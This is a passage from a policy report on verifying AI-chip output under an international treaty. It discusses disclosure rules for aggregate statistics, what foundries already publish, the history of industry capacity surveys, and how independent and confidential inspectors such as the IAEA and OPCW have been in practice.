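- **Minimum frequency.** The total needs a minimum number of contributors, usually three. A total with one contributor is simply that firm's figure. With two, each firm can subtract its own figure and find the other's.
- **Dominance.** The total is unsafe if its few largest contributors make up more than a set percentage of it.
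- **The p% rule.** The total is unsafe if everyone except the two largest contributors adds up to less than p percent of the largest one's figure.

The p% rule assumes that the second-largest firm can best estimate the largest firm's output. It subtracts its own output from the total, which leaves the largest firm's output plus that of all the smaller firms. The smaller firms' combined output is therefore the error in the estimate, and the rule requires that error to be large enough.

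Suppose producer A makes 90 units, B makes 7 and C makes 3. B subtracts its 7 from the published total of 100 and estimates A's output at 93, which is only about 3 percent too high. The error equals C's output of 3 units, but a 10 percent rule would require an error of at least 9.

| Test | Result for 90, 7 and 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | Three | Safe |
| Largest firm has no more than 90% | Exactly 90% | Just safe |
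| Two largest firms have no more than 90% | 97% | Unsafe |
| 10% rule | C makes 3, and the rule needs 9 | Unsafe |

The one-firm dominance test is a poor guide to disclosure risk because it ignores what the second-largest firm knows. In an example from sdcTools, two firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. Neither firm's share is close to 90 percent, yet the smaller of the two can subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the larger one's to within 2 percent.

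If B and C stayed the same size, the total would pass the 10% rule only if A made 30 units or fewer. Aggregation across firms therefore protects the largest producer least when production is most concentrated, and production of advanced chips is extremely concentrated. Industry estimates commonly put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 percent, although they define "advanced" differently.

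A total for a wider market would better protect each company's figures. In the second quarter of 2025, TSMC had about 70 percent of all foundry revenue and Samsung, the second-largest foundry, had about 7 percent. If Samsung subtracted its own revenue from the total and treated the rest as TSMC's, its estimate would be about a third too high, because the rest would include the smaller foundries' 23 percent. Wafer capacity is spread more evenly than foundry revenue because it includes companies that make memory and other chips of their own. The OECD puts the ten largest chipmakers at around half of world capacity. Knometa (2022), which counts only integrated circuits, puts the top five alone at 56 percent of capacity at the end of 2020, up from about 40 percent a decade or so earlier.

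However, a treaty between states needs a total for AI chips. Taiwan's total would be TSMC's output, and China's would be largely SMIC's. A world total would not help much, because if the United States learned from its allies how many AI dies they had made, it could subtract that number from the world total to get China's.

Totals across a foundry's customers fail in the same way if one customer dominates. Suppose one designer buys 80 of every 100 AI dies, another buys 14 and the rest buy 6. By subtracting its own purchases from the total, the second designer can estimate the largest buyer's purchases at 86. That is 7.5% too high, so the total would again fail a 10% rule.

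Agencies normally withhold an unsafe figure, and often a safe one beside it so that readers cannot recover the first by subtraction. In an example from sdcTools, a sector produces €56,600 million in three parts. If the agency publishes the total and two parts of €47,600 million and €8,002 million, the third must be €998 million. A treaty body would also have to watch for subtraction across time, since a year's total minus three published quarters gives the fourth. Withholding figures is of limited use to a treaty body anyway, because the unsafe figure is the one the parties want.

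sdcTools also advises agencies to keep the percentages in their dominance and p% rules secret. States that had negotiated those percentages in a treaty would all know them.

### What foundries already publish

Reporting a total compromises a foundry's secrecy only to the extent that it adds to what others already know. Much is already public about TSMC, which publishes its revenue every month, its wafer shipments every quarter and, in its annual report, the share of sales that went to each of its largest customers, without naming them.

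TSMC also divides its wafer revenue by process. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned 3 percent of that revenue from 2-nanometre chips, 30 percent from 3-nanometre, 33 percent from 5-nanometre and 11 percent from 7-nanometre (TSMC, 2026). Its total revenue for those three months was NT$1,270 billion (TSMC, *2026 Monthly Revenue*, 2026). Applying the 5-nanometre share to that total gives roughly US$13 billion. TSMC therefore shipped about 650,000 5-nanometre wafers in the quarter if each sells for $20,000, or about 810,000 if the price is $16,000. Both estimates are somewhat high, because part of TSMC's revenue comes from packaging and other services.

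Even an exact wafer count would not give the number of AI chips. According to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, TSMC's 5-nanometre line includes its 4-nanometre variants, and therefore Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 processors. It also covers phone chips and many other products. TSMC reports "excellent progress" on its 2-nanometre process in 2025 but gives no yield percentage.

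SMIC and Samsung disclose less. SMIC's quarterly results include its total capacity and utilization but do not separate its advanced processes from the older ones that make up most of its business. Samsung reports sales for its whole chip division and for memory, but subtracting memory from the total leaves a figure that combines the foundry with Samsung's own chip-design business.

| Company | Regularly publishes | A total of good AI dies would add |
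|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Monthly revenue, wafer shipments, revenue by process, shares of its largest customers | The number of AI dies, and a better estimate of their yield |
| SMIC | Total capacity, utilization, wafer shipments | The size of its advanced production |
| Samsung | Sales of the chip division and of memory | The first official figure for a major part of its foundry's output |

Others sell more detailed estimates. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* covers the capacity, product type and process of individual fabs, including those of TSMC, SMIC and Samsung. SEMI's *World Fab Watch* (2026) lists more than 1,600 fabs and pilot lines. Leaks to the trade press fill some gaps, though less reliably. In June, unnamed supply-chain sources told SemiMedia (2026) that monthly wafer starts at one TSMC fab had fallen from about 200,000 to 150,000 since the start of the year.

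A published count of AI dies would therefore reveal something new about all three companies, but it would probably harm SMIC the most. TSMC's investors and rivals can already follow its advanced processes quarter by quarter, whereas an exact Chinese total would settle much of the American argument over Huawei's output. This comparison is an inference from what each company discloses, and none of them has said what such a total would be worth.

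### The industry's own capacity statistics

Chipmakers once ran an aggregated reporting scheme that covered much of the information a verifier would want. Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics, or SICAS, began in 1994 with the support of the American, European, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese trade associations. Any chipmaker could join, and SICAS had 27 members by 2009.

According to SICAS (2009), members reported each quarter how many wafers they could process and how many they had started. They left out wafers that other companies made for them, to avoid counting any wafer twice. The reports went to outside agencies in each region, which passed them to a central agency that calculated world totals. Members, like everyone else outside the collecting agencies, could see only those totals.

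The totals were fairly detailed. SICAS divided the main type of chip into eight bands by feature size, and in 2007 it split the finest band in two as more production moved there. It also published separate figures for foundries, which used 83.1 percent of their capacity in the second quarter of 2009, up from 50.1 percent in the first, as the industry recovered from the financial crisis. For the last quarter of 2010, Semiconductor Digest's *SICAS 4Q10 data* (2011) lists 898,200 wafers started in the finest band, below 60 nanometres, against a capacity of 930,300 wafers a week.

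The two largest foundries, TSMC and its Taiwanese competitor UMC, then left, as did Nanya, a memory maker. Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) reports that the gap began with the data for the second quarter of 2011 and made most comparisons with earlier quarters invalid.

According to EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012), TSMC's spokeswoman said the company regarded detailed capacity figures, such as those for each process, as trade secrets. UMC then left the survey because it would have been the only Taiwanese foundry remaining. "The results would have reflected a data pool of one," its spokesman said. When the companies left, industry analyst Bill McClean guessed that they didn't want such detail published because they held so much of the world's foundry capacity. He estimated that SICAS had covered 88 percent of world chip capacity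 in its early years, 70 percent just before the Taiwanese companies left and 57 percent afterward. SICAS's executive committee ended the report after the figures for the last quarter of 2011.

Two firms accounted for most of the total, so readers could use it to estimate those firms' figures even if the collecting agencies kept every member's report secret. Neither foundry complained to EE Times that the agencies had leaked anything. UMC's remark also shows how one departure can cause another, because every firm that leaves makes the remaining ones easier to identify.

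A sister programme for chip sales, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), had similar trouble but survived. AMD left in late 2011 and Intel soon after. They said only that taking part no longer made sense, but together they sold nearly all the world's microprocessors, so each could have found the other's sales by subtraction. EE Times' *SIA committed to data programs, says chief* reports how WSTS had solved an earlier case of this problem. In 2004 Xilinx and Altera held more than 90 percent of the market for programmable logic chips, so WSTS merged that category with a larger one.

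That solution does not suit an AI treaty. A verifier could hide everyone's output by merging the counts of AI processors and phone chips, but the total would no longer show how many AI processors anyone had made.

The comparison with SICAS has limits. Membership was voluntary and the benefits were modest, so TSMC lost little by leaving, whereas a treaty would presumably require foundries to report. SICAS also published its results, so rivals, customers and investors could see them. A foundry might agree to report the same totals to only a few governments, although those governments may be the readers it worries about most.

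### What a total can verify

A total verifies almost nothing by itself. If the fab in the earlier example diverts 141,000 good dies a month and the world's declared output is 3 million, the published total will be about 5 percent too low, and nobody outside the fab could tell without auditing the entries that make it up.

Statistical programmes check their data for mistakes. According to WSTS's *Partners*, outside agents collect each member's sales figures, review them for "completeness, consistency and plausibility", and ask the company about anything odd. This would catch a misplaced decimal point, but it would be much less likely to catch a firm that under-reported by a third every month, because its figures would be consistent with each other.

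sdcTools warns that a company may refuse to answer a survey, or answer it inaccurately, if it thinks the published table will expose its data. Better confidentiality can make such a company more honest, but it doesn't change the incentives of a government that has ordered a fab to build a secret stock of chips.

WSTS's *Information Management* adds that WSTS never receives an individual company's sales. A treaty body built on that model, like the readers of its reports, would not see individual companies' figures and would rely entirely on its agents to audit them. Even with cryptographic commitments, auditors would have to compare the entries with the wafers.

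Auditors would not need to visit every fab every month. If an agreement covers 12 fabs and auditors visit two at random each month, a fab that cheats all year has an 89 percent chance of receiving at least one visit (1 − (5/6)¹² ≈ 0.89). The chance of detection is probably lower, because a visit might not expose the cheating.

Totals are more useful when they come from two largely independent groups of companies. For example, deliveries of high-bandwidth memory can be used to check the number of processors. The three memory makers may also be able to report a total safely. If their shares were 50, 30 and 20 percent, the firm with 30 percent could subtract its own output from the total to estimate the leader's, but the result would be 40 percent too high. A 10% rule requires an error of at least 10 percent.

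But adding up different products weakens this check. Suppose the memory makers deliver 1.2 million stacks, enough for 200,000 processors with six stacks each or 150,000 with eight. A verifier who sees only the total could miss 50,000 processors. The verifier would need the figures for each model, and each model usually has one designer and one foundry.

SEMI collects confidential sales and shipment data from companies that supply chipmakers with equipment and materials, and publishes market totals. These totals could show that the world was buying far more blank wafers than the foundries' declarations implied, but not which fab had used the extra ones.

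Comparing totals also requires companies to define their terms the same way. After SICAS ended, Jewell (2014), in *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising*, divided TSMC's and UMC's published wafer shipments by their published capacity. The result was above 100 percent in some quarters, which he attributed to differences in definitions and timing. An inspector who found a similar discrepancy in a treaty declaration would have to determine whether it resulted from cheating or from the way the figures were recorded.

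### Delay and rounding

Recent business data are the most valuable to competitors, as the Government Analysis Function notes, so a foundry would benefit somewhat from delayed reporting. Designers release new AI processors about once a year. A rival that found out in December how many dies a fab had made the previous December would learn little about the next launch.

Delaying publication does not weaken detection if the verifier sees current figures, although other governments have to trust the verifier in the meantime. Delay does much more harm if the verifier also has to wait. With a six-month lag, the cheating fab could divert 846,000 dies before anyone checked its first false figure. Many of the scrapped wafers and rejected dies that might have exposed the diversion would also be gone. The fab could reduce this harm by committing to its records every month and keeping its scrap.

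Annual totals can also hide a diversion. A one-off diversion of 141,000 dies is nearly half of the example fab's declared output for a month, but only 4 percent of that for the year. An auditor looking for sudden changes might notice the diversion in a monthly total but would probably miss it in an annual one.

Rounding can also help a fab cheat if it happens before the verifier sees the figure. If the fab rounds to the nearest 50,000, it reports its 288,000 good dies as 300,000. It could make almost 325,000 and report the same number, leaving about 37,000 dies a month undeclared, or 444,000 a year. The verifier should therefore receive exact figures and round only what it passes on. It should also add the figures from different fabs before rounding. If it rounded the figures of four fabs separately, the total could be wrong by up to 100,000 dies, compared with 25,000 if it rounded only the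 total.

Rounding protects a dominant producer poorly. If an agency rounds the total in the three-producer example to the nearest 20, readers know only that the true total is between 90 and 110. B subtracts its own 7 and concludes that A and C together made between 83 and 103. This makes B less sure of A's output, but because A's output is most of the total, every other reader is just as unsure of the total.

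## Trusted third parties

Before anyone can round a fab's figures or add them to a total, someone has to check the exact numbers. A trusted third party is a body independent of both sides that does this and reports only the conclusion. Ilhan and colleagues proposed neutral authorities to certify that nobody had tampered with a chip, and a chip count would need a similar authority.

A trusted third party needs the competence to find cheating, independence from both sides, and the discipline to keep silent about everything else it sees. A former TSMC engineer could spot working dies in a scrap bin, but Beijing would doubt the engineer's independence. A retired Swiss judge might be independent and discreet, but would lack the expertise to tell working dies from defective ones.

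### Four candidates

An international inspectorate has the best record of catching false declarations. Baker found no known case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a declared nuclear site under full IAEA safeguards. Soon after North Korea accepted inspections, the IAEA found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had reported, the nuclear equivalent of under-reporting chips. But inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, even though part of it was housed next to declared buildings.

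A new chip inspectorate would lack that experience. Most people who know advanced fabs have worked for the few companies that own or equip them, so the inspectorate would have to hire people with conflicts of interest or spend years training others.

A third-party inspectorate's independence would depend partly on who paid its staff. In the 1990s, many of the UN inspectors who searched Iraq for banned weapons were on loan from governments. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the operation to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The UN directly employed the staff of the inspectorate that replaced it.

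Trusted third parties can still face political pressure. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, told Gevorgyan (*IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, 2026) that opposing states push the agency's leadership, with Western governments emphasizing what Iran withholds and Russia and China emphasizing its cooperation.

Audit firms know how to reconcile records and already have offices in Taiwan, South Korea, China and the United States, but they know much less about testing dies. A firm that the foundry chose and paid would also have a reason not to upset it, although the treaty body could hire the firm instead. Confidentiality agreements don't guarantee secrecy either. In Australia, a PwC partner who had signed such agreements while advising the government on tax rules shared the government's plans with colleagues, and the firm used the plans to win clients.

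A neutral state's agency could offer independence, but its neutrality is hard to check from outside. The CIA secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG for decades while it sold cipher machines to governments around the world. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known of the link since 1993. Countries with the right expertise also tend not to be neutral about chips. The Netherlands, home to ASML, restricts what the company may sell to China.

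Toolmakers are the most competent third parties, because their engineers already service the machines, but they are also the least independent, because they depend on foundries for sales and on their own governments for export licences. A supplier can also gain from a customer's process data, as the theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets for Tokyo Electron's benefit shows.

The ratings below are judgements based on these cases.

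| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspectorate | Strong on counting, but new to fabs | Fair, if it pays its own staff | Good inside the plant, weaker once governments receive reports |
| Audit firm | Strong on records, weak on chips | Weak if the foundry pays | Fair, with conflicts between clients |
| Neutral state's agency | Would need to hire specialists | Depends on the state's alliances | Fair, but a target for foreign intelligence |
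| Toolmaker | Strongest on machines | Weak | Weak, because it can use what it learns |

An inspectorate looks like the best choice to lead verification. It could hire auditors to check the records and call in a toolmaker's engineer to settle a dispute about a machine.

### Have inspectorates kept secrets?

Premise 3 of the foundries' objection was that what inspectors see will leak or be used against the firm. The best evidence against it comes from the IAEA's 1998 history, *The Evolution of IAEA Safeguards*. In a passage that Baker quotes, the agency reported no substantiated disclosure of safeguards information since 1970, and no complaint about one from any government whose facilities it inspected. However, the agency was assessing its own record, which has been worse since then.

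The clearest failures concern confidential reports to governments. In 2015 the Associated Press obtained a private arrangement between Iran and the IAEA over the military site at Parchin. Iranian experts were to collect soil samples, photographs and video there, according to Worthy News' *Iran angered by IAEA leak on secret side deals after Parchin report*. Some years later Reuters reported from another confidential document that Iran planned to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges at Natanz. Iran's ambassador threatened legal action and complained that such reports reach the media before the agency declassifies them (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*).

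Confidential reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) continue to reach the press. On 13 November 2026 the Associated Press saw one on Iran the day the agency sent it to member states, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Two days later Iran's foreign ministry blamed American and European pressure for repeated leaks, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026).

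Nobody has established who passed on these documents, but the timing suggests that at least some leaks come from the governments that receive them, not from inspectors. Sending a report to many governments is risky even if each is fairly careful. If each of the 35 members of the IAEA's board had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking a given report, the chance of at least one leak would be 51 percent (1 − 0.98³⁵). With three recipients, it would be 6 percent. A plan to install centrifuges is much like a foundry's plan to install new machines, so a chip inspectorate should keep such details out of its reports.

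A verifier's own files are also a target for spying. In May 2025 the IAEA told member states in a confidential report that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, according to Murphy of Reuters, which had seen the report. Iran called the accusation slanderous. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the episode dated back a few years, according to JNS's *IAEA chief watchdog not in a position to determine peaceful nature*. A state that can read an inspectorate's files might learn which boxes the inspectors plan to open, or take another country's process secrets.

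Iran has made more serious accusations in return, which remain unproven. Iranian sources said in June 2025 that Iran's confidential communications with the agency had gone to Israel, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* found no concrete evidence in the first documents published by Iran's supporters, but JNS is sympathetic to Israel, so its judgement isn't neutral either. In September 2026 Iran said that earlier breaches had helped saboteurs attack its nuclear sites, according to its state news agency, IRNA (*Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage*, 2026). In November its nuclear chief accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*,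 2026).

In a smaller incident, which neither side disputes, two IAEA inspectors visited Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May 2025 and afterwards took to Vienna some pages describing part of its interior, which they should have left at the agency's workplace on the site. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency returned the pages on 26 May and regretted the oversight, but it denied any breach of confidentiality because they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. Iran disagreed and barred both inspectors. Inspectors could make the same mistake with papers from the locked cabinet in the imagined fab visit, and a page describing a fab could be worth more to a rival.

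### The breach at the chemical weapons inspectorate

The OPCW has had a proven breach of confidentiality by its own inspectors. In 2018 it investigated an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. Its final report in March 2019 found that someone had probably used a toxic chemical containing chlorine. In May a website published a dissenting engineering assessment of two cylinders found there, written by a man the OPCW calls Inspector A.

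The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes how Inspector A recruited university professors to help him, although his team leader had told him not to contact outsiders. He corresponded with them through a private Gmail account and gave them a USB drive. He said the drive held only public material, but a forensic examination found files on it from the organization's most secret category, "Highly Protected". A former colleague, Inspector B, kept discussing secret details of the case with staff after his contract ended.

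Outside investigators interviewed 29 people. Both inspectors refused to cooperate, and the investigators could not establish who had given the assessment to the website. Russian and Syrian supporters hailed the two men as whistle-blowers, according to *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*.

The case shows that an inspector with strong convictions can ignore both a secrecy agreement and a direct order. It has little to do with industrial espionage, since the information concerned an alleged attack rather than a company's process, and the inspectors disagreed with the official findings. A chip inspectorate would still need a protected way for staff to record dissent. Otherwise, someone who believed the inspectorate was covering up a violation might publish a foundry's data.

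Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that a foundry's secrets will certainly leak. No publicly documented case shows an IAEA or OPCW inspector passing a company's manufacturing secrets to a competitor. The most damaging known theft of nuclear industrial secrets was by an industry insider, A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s while working for a contractor. But undetected leaks leave no record, and few chemical or nuclear plants hold secrets that rivals want as badly as TSMC's. The weaker claim that a long-running inspectorate will leak something confidential is well supported.

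### Rules for the people who go inside

Inspectorates have had duties of secrecy from the start. The IAEA's 1965 safeguards rules, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, barred staff from disclosing commercial and industrial secrets. Baker notes that Japan, a leader in several of the industries concerned, later pressed for especially strict rules. A 1998 agreement with the European Community requires the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect such secrets (Centre for International Law, *1998 Protocol Additional to the Safeguards Agreement*).

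**Refusing inspectors.** States can reject individual inspectors under both the nuclear and chemical inspection systems. Iran has used this right heavily. In 2023 it barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, and in 2025 it called removing inspectors a "sovereign prerogative" and said it would accept replacements (IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)). Replacements may not know the plants as well.

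An agreement on chips could instead let each side reject a fixed number of inspectors without giving a reason, as some courts do with jurors. If three governments could each reject ten from a pool of 60, at least 30 would remain. But if only eight of the 60 were process engineers, one government could reject them all, so each speciality would need its own limit.

The OPCW's secrecy agreements remain in effect after staff leave, and its investigation report gives no end date. Rules published by the US Bureau of Industry and Security describe a ban on disclosure that lasts through employment and five years afterward. Five years might be enough for yield figures, but it is too short for some recipes. For example, TSMC began mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018, and SMIC could still learn from how it did so.

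Inspectors' promises of secrecy are not enough to protect a foundry's data, because governments may be able to request it from the inspectorate. Under its rules, the OPCW may give certain confidential declarations to other member states on request, and those states must then protect them. A foundry would therefore want the treaty to specify which figures can leave the inspectorate.

International inspectors normally have legal immunity for their official work, so that a host country cannot arrest them for what they find. This immunity would also prevent a Taiwanese prosecutor from charging an inspector who sold a foundry's process recipe. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the OPCW's director-general to waive immunity after a serious breach, but doesn't require it.

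A foundry would prefer automatic waiver of an inspector's immunity, but a host government could then threaten any inspector with a false accusation. It would be safer to let an independent panel decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. A waiver achieves little if the inspector has gone home to a country that will not extradite. The inspectorate could hold back part of each inspector's pay until the secrecy period ended, which would at least give former staff something to lose.

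**Sanctions on those who benefit.** The U.S. Code also punishes people who exploit leaks of confidential business information from chemical inspections. The United States can refuse entry to anyone who traffics in such information once an American owner has proved its claim. The ban also covers executives and controlling shareholders of a company involved in an unauthorized disclosure, and their spouses, minor children and agents. Other sanctions in the same section draw on laws on arms sales, sensitive exports and foreign aid.

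For a foundry, this idea is more useful than punishing the inspector alone, because a stolen recipe is worth little without a company to use it. An equipment maker that sells to American fabs would have much to lose, but SMIC would have less to lose because US export controls already cut it off from much American technology.

### Outsiders who already see fab secrets

Foundries already let outsiders see information that they would hesitate to show an inspector.

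Customers send their own auditors. Carmakers and their suppliers, for example, check fabs against quality standards such as the German car industry's VDA 6.3. Their auditors walk the production line, question staff and examine control charts, which show how measurements vary from wafer to wafer. These charts can reveal how stable a process is and where it causes trouble. The auditors are bound by non-disclosure agreements, and foundries commonly show them the most sensitive documents on site without giving them copies. A foundry can also refuse a request, but it may lose the order.

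Security certification is closer to treaty inspection. Makers of chips for bank cards and passports often need a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international security standard. A licensed laboratory, supervised by a government agency such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, visits the sites where the chips are designed, made and tested. The auditors check who can enter, how the site protects design files, whether it can account for wafers and dies, and how it destroys scrap. Public certification reports list TSMC fabs among the production sites.

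The laboratories work under confidentiality agreements and depend on government recognition, which they could lose after a serious leak. Their work has given them experience with several of the tasks a chip inspector would do. But they check whether a fab's procedures are sound and don't verify its reported total output. The fab also wants them to succeed, because its customer needs the certificate.

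In trade disputes, foundries and other chipmakers have opened their accounts to a foreign government. The American memory maker Micron asked for duties on South Korean DRAM in 1992, arguing that Samsung and two other firms were selling it too cheaply. In such antidumping cases, the US Commerce Department asks producers for detailed costs and sends officials to check the answers against company ledgers. The officials often tour the plant too. Because the cost of a working chip depends on yield, they can estimate the yield fairly closely.

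The US Department of Commerce shares some of the confidential figures it collects in trade cases. Under a protective order, Micron's outside lawyers and consultants could see confidential data from its Korean rivals to argue the case, but could not show it to Micron. Anyone who breaks such an order can be barred from practising before the department for up to seven years. The US International Trade Commission, which handles another part of these cases, publishes summaries of breaches of its own orders. Many of the breaches are careless, such as a lawyer forgetting to remove a confidential figure from a public filing.

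This is strong evidence that a foreign firm's secrets can pass through a rival's legal team without ending the system. But the system depends on the agency that issues the order being able to damage the lawyers' careers, and the agency may have no such power over an inspector from another country.

The fourth example involves China. American law requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to use auditors that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US regulator, can inspect. China had long refused access to audit files, saying they might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in Chinese companies' shares, and in August 2022 the two countries reached an agreement.

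More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong. They read unredacted files on eight audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and interviewed the auditors. They could view some items, such as personal data, but not keep copies. US law makes inspection material confidential, but the board may share it with the Securities and Exchange Commission and some other authorities. The access was sufficient for the inspectors to find serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

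The agreement shows that Beijing can accept inspections by American officials, but not that it would accept them in a fab. The PCAOB reads auditors' files, which might include inventories and costs, but there is no reason for them to include a process recipe. Companies can also avoid inspection by delisting from American exchanges. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies announced plans to leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited low trading volumes and administrative costs, though many observers suspected that Beijing did not want American inspectors to see their files. SMIC had already delisted from New York in 2019.

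The PCAOB has also had a leak. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG in the United States obtained confidential lists of which of its audits the board planned to inspect, with help from current and former board employees. KPMG paid $50 million to settle the case in 2019. The leak exposed the board's inspection plans, not any company's trade secrets. From a similar leak at a fab, the host would learn which boxes to tidy up. In the imagined fab visit, inspectors would choose their samples on the spot, so there would be no such plan to steal.

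### A body that Beijing, Washington and Taipei could accept

Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made, is the hardest case for any third party. China regards the island as part of its territory and opposes its membership in organizations of states. Taiwan's government would not let China represent TSMC, and the United States would not sign an agreement that excluded the company.

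The three-way agreement behind Taiwan's nuclear inspections is a partial precedent for using a third party. The United States already had the right to inspect nuclear material and equipment that it supplied to Taiwan, and the agreement let the IAEA carry out the inspections. It took effect in December 1971, the same month the agency recognized Beijing in place of Taiwan's government, which had held China's seat until then. The IAEA kept inspecting after that change, and after Washington broke off formal relations with Taipei in 1979. It describes its contacts there as non-governmental and refers to the island as "Taiwan, China". Taiwan has also accepted the wider access of the Additional Protocol since the late 1990s.

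This would settle some legal and diplomatic problems for a chip inspectorate. Inspectors could enter Taiwanese plants without anyone recognizing Taiwan as a state. Beijing has tolerated such an arrangement for half a century. Taipei dislikes the wording, but the inspections have continued.

The nuclear agreement does not settle who would enforce the rules. Taiwan worked towards a nuclear weapon in the 1970s and 1980s, and American pressure did much to stop it. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and Washington then made Taiwan shut down the reactor that concerned it most. The United States could do this because Taiwan depended on it for weapons and nuclear fuel.

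The United States could plausibly guarantee that Taiwan had no nuclear weapons because it did not want Taiwan to have them. It has no comparable interest in TSMC making few chips, since American companies buy most of TSMC's AI processors. China would be asking the United States, a party to the agreement, to police its own main supplier.

Taiwan would object to an inspectorate whose governing board followed the IAEA's model, because China would sit on the board and could receive reports about TSMC, while Taiwan would have no seat and no right to see reports about SMIC. Limiting every report to whether the declaration was correct would reduce this imbalance but not remove it. China might also insist on declaring Taiwan's fabs as Chinese facilities, which no Taiwanese government could accept.

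Taiwan's membership in the World Trade Organization offers another model. Taiwan joined in January 2002, a few weeks after China, as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". A chip agreement could similarly admit "chip-producing territories" and give Taiwan a vote without calling it a state. But Beijing accepted the WTO formula in a friendlier period. It let Taiwan observe the World Health Organization's annual assembly from 2009 to 2016 but has opposed its attendance since, so it would probably resist a new seat today.

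A private contract may be easier. TSMC could hire the inspectorate directly, much as foundries admit certification laboratories, and the governments could separately agree to accept its findings. Both sides have used nominally private bodies before. The United States conducts its relations with Taiwan through a non-profit corporation, and Taipei and Beijing negotiated more than 20 agreements through two foundations. Beijing suspended that channel in 2016, so a similar arrangement for inspections might not survive a change in politics.

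The contract would need to settle who could visit. Chinese inspectors would face Taiwan's restrictions on visitors from the mainland as well as TSMC's fear of espionage, and American inspectors at SMIC would meet similar resistance. The agreement could bar Chinese, American and Taiwanese nationals from visiting any of the fabs. This would exclude much of the world's chipmaking talent, but South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Europe have enough experienced engineers for a small team. Beijing might still object to South Koreans and Japanese as American allies.

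Letting each side choose half the team would be a poor substitute. The Korean War armistice created a commission of four countries to check that neither side brought in reinforcements. The UN side chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the communist side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The members disagreed about violations, and in 1956 the UN side made the inspection teams leave the South. A chip inspectorate would need a chair with a deciding vote, or a rule requiring it to publish unresolved discrepancies even when its members cannot agree on the cause.

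Even with a well-chosen team, governments would have to settle who answers for a violation. If the team found 50,000 undeclared dies at TSMC, Beijing would complain to Washington, since it would not deal with Taipei as one government to another. Washington would then have to decide whether to answer for a foundry it neither owns nor governs.

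## When a secrecy claim is sincere and what buys consent

Even inspectors trusted by every government would meet managers who refused to show them something. Suppose TSMC closes a bay to inspectors, citing trade secrets. The company may fear a real loss. It may be bargaining, and willing to open the bay for a subsidy or a higher production cap, or it may be hiding undeclared wafers. TSMC would give much the same explanation in each case, so inspectors would have to judge the claim by what the company does.

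### Telling the motives apart

The most useful test of whether a secrecy claim is sincere is to offer the fab another way to answer the inspectors' question. A fab worried about its recipe should accept a box count at the bay's entrances, because the count reveals no machine settings, while a cheating fab has reason to refuse any method that would work.

Suppose one fab in ten cheats, and 80 percent of honest fabs and 95 percent of cheating ones would refuse to open a bay. A refusal then raises the chance that a fab is cheating from 10 percent to only about 12 percent. Suppose also that, among the fabs that refuse, 5 percent of the honest ones and 60 percent of the cheating ones reject the box count too. The chance that a fab is cheating after both refusals is about 61 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why the second refusal deserves more attention than the first.

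Inspectors can also ask whether the firm shows the same facts to anyone else. TSMC already shows customers its defect-density trends, so it could not easily claim that revealing anything about its yield would ruin it. But a firm may reasonably trust one recipient more than another. The Office of Technology Assessment found that a few American drug companies admitted British government inspectors because they wanted to sell sterile drugs in Britain. The British agency needed a company's permission before it released any information, so those companies could still object sincerely to inspectors who were free to release information without it.

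A firm's knowledge of its own industry can make its fear of disclosure more credible. A study for the American chemical industry's trade association found that many chemical companies obtained rivals' compliance reports by having consultants or law firms request them anonymously. Companies that did this had good reason to expect their rivals to do the same.

Whether a firm accepts payment is a poor test of whether its secrecy claim is sincere. A firm that drops its objection for $100 million may have been bluffing, or may have expected to lose $80 million from disclosure. The signs in the table are inferences from these incentives, and a firm may have more than one motive.

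| Evidence | Real fear of loss | Bargaining position | Cover for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to an equally informative alternative | Accepts, perhaps with changes | Holds out for a concession | Refuses, or proposes one with a gap |
| Scope of the objection | Particular items | Broad at first, narrower as talks go on | Moves to wherever inspectors want to look |
| Disclosure of the same facts to others | Rare or tightly controlled | Often routine | Not a reliable sign |
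| Response to payment | Accepts if it covers the likely loss | Accepts if it is high enough | Takes it and finds a new objection |

### Why silence does not give a foundry away

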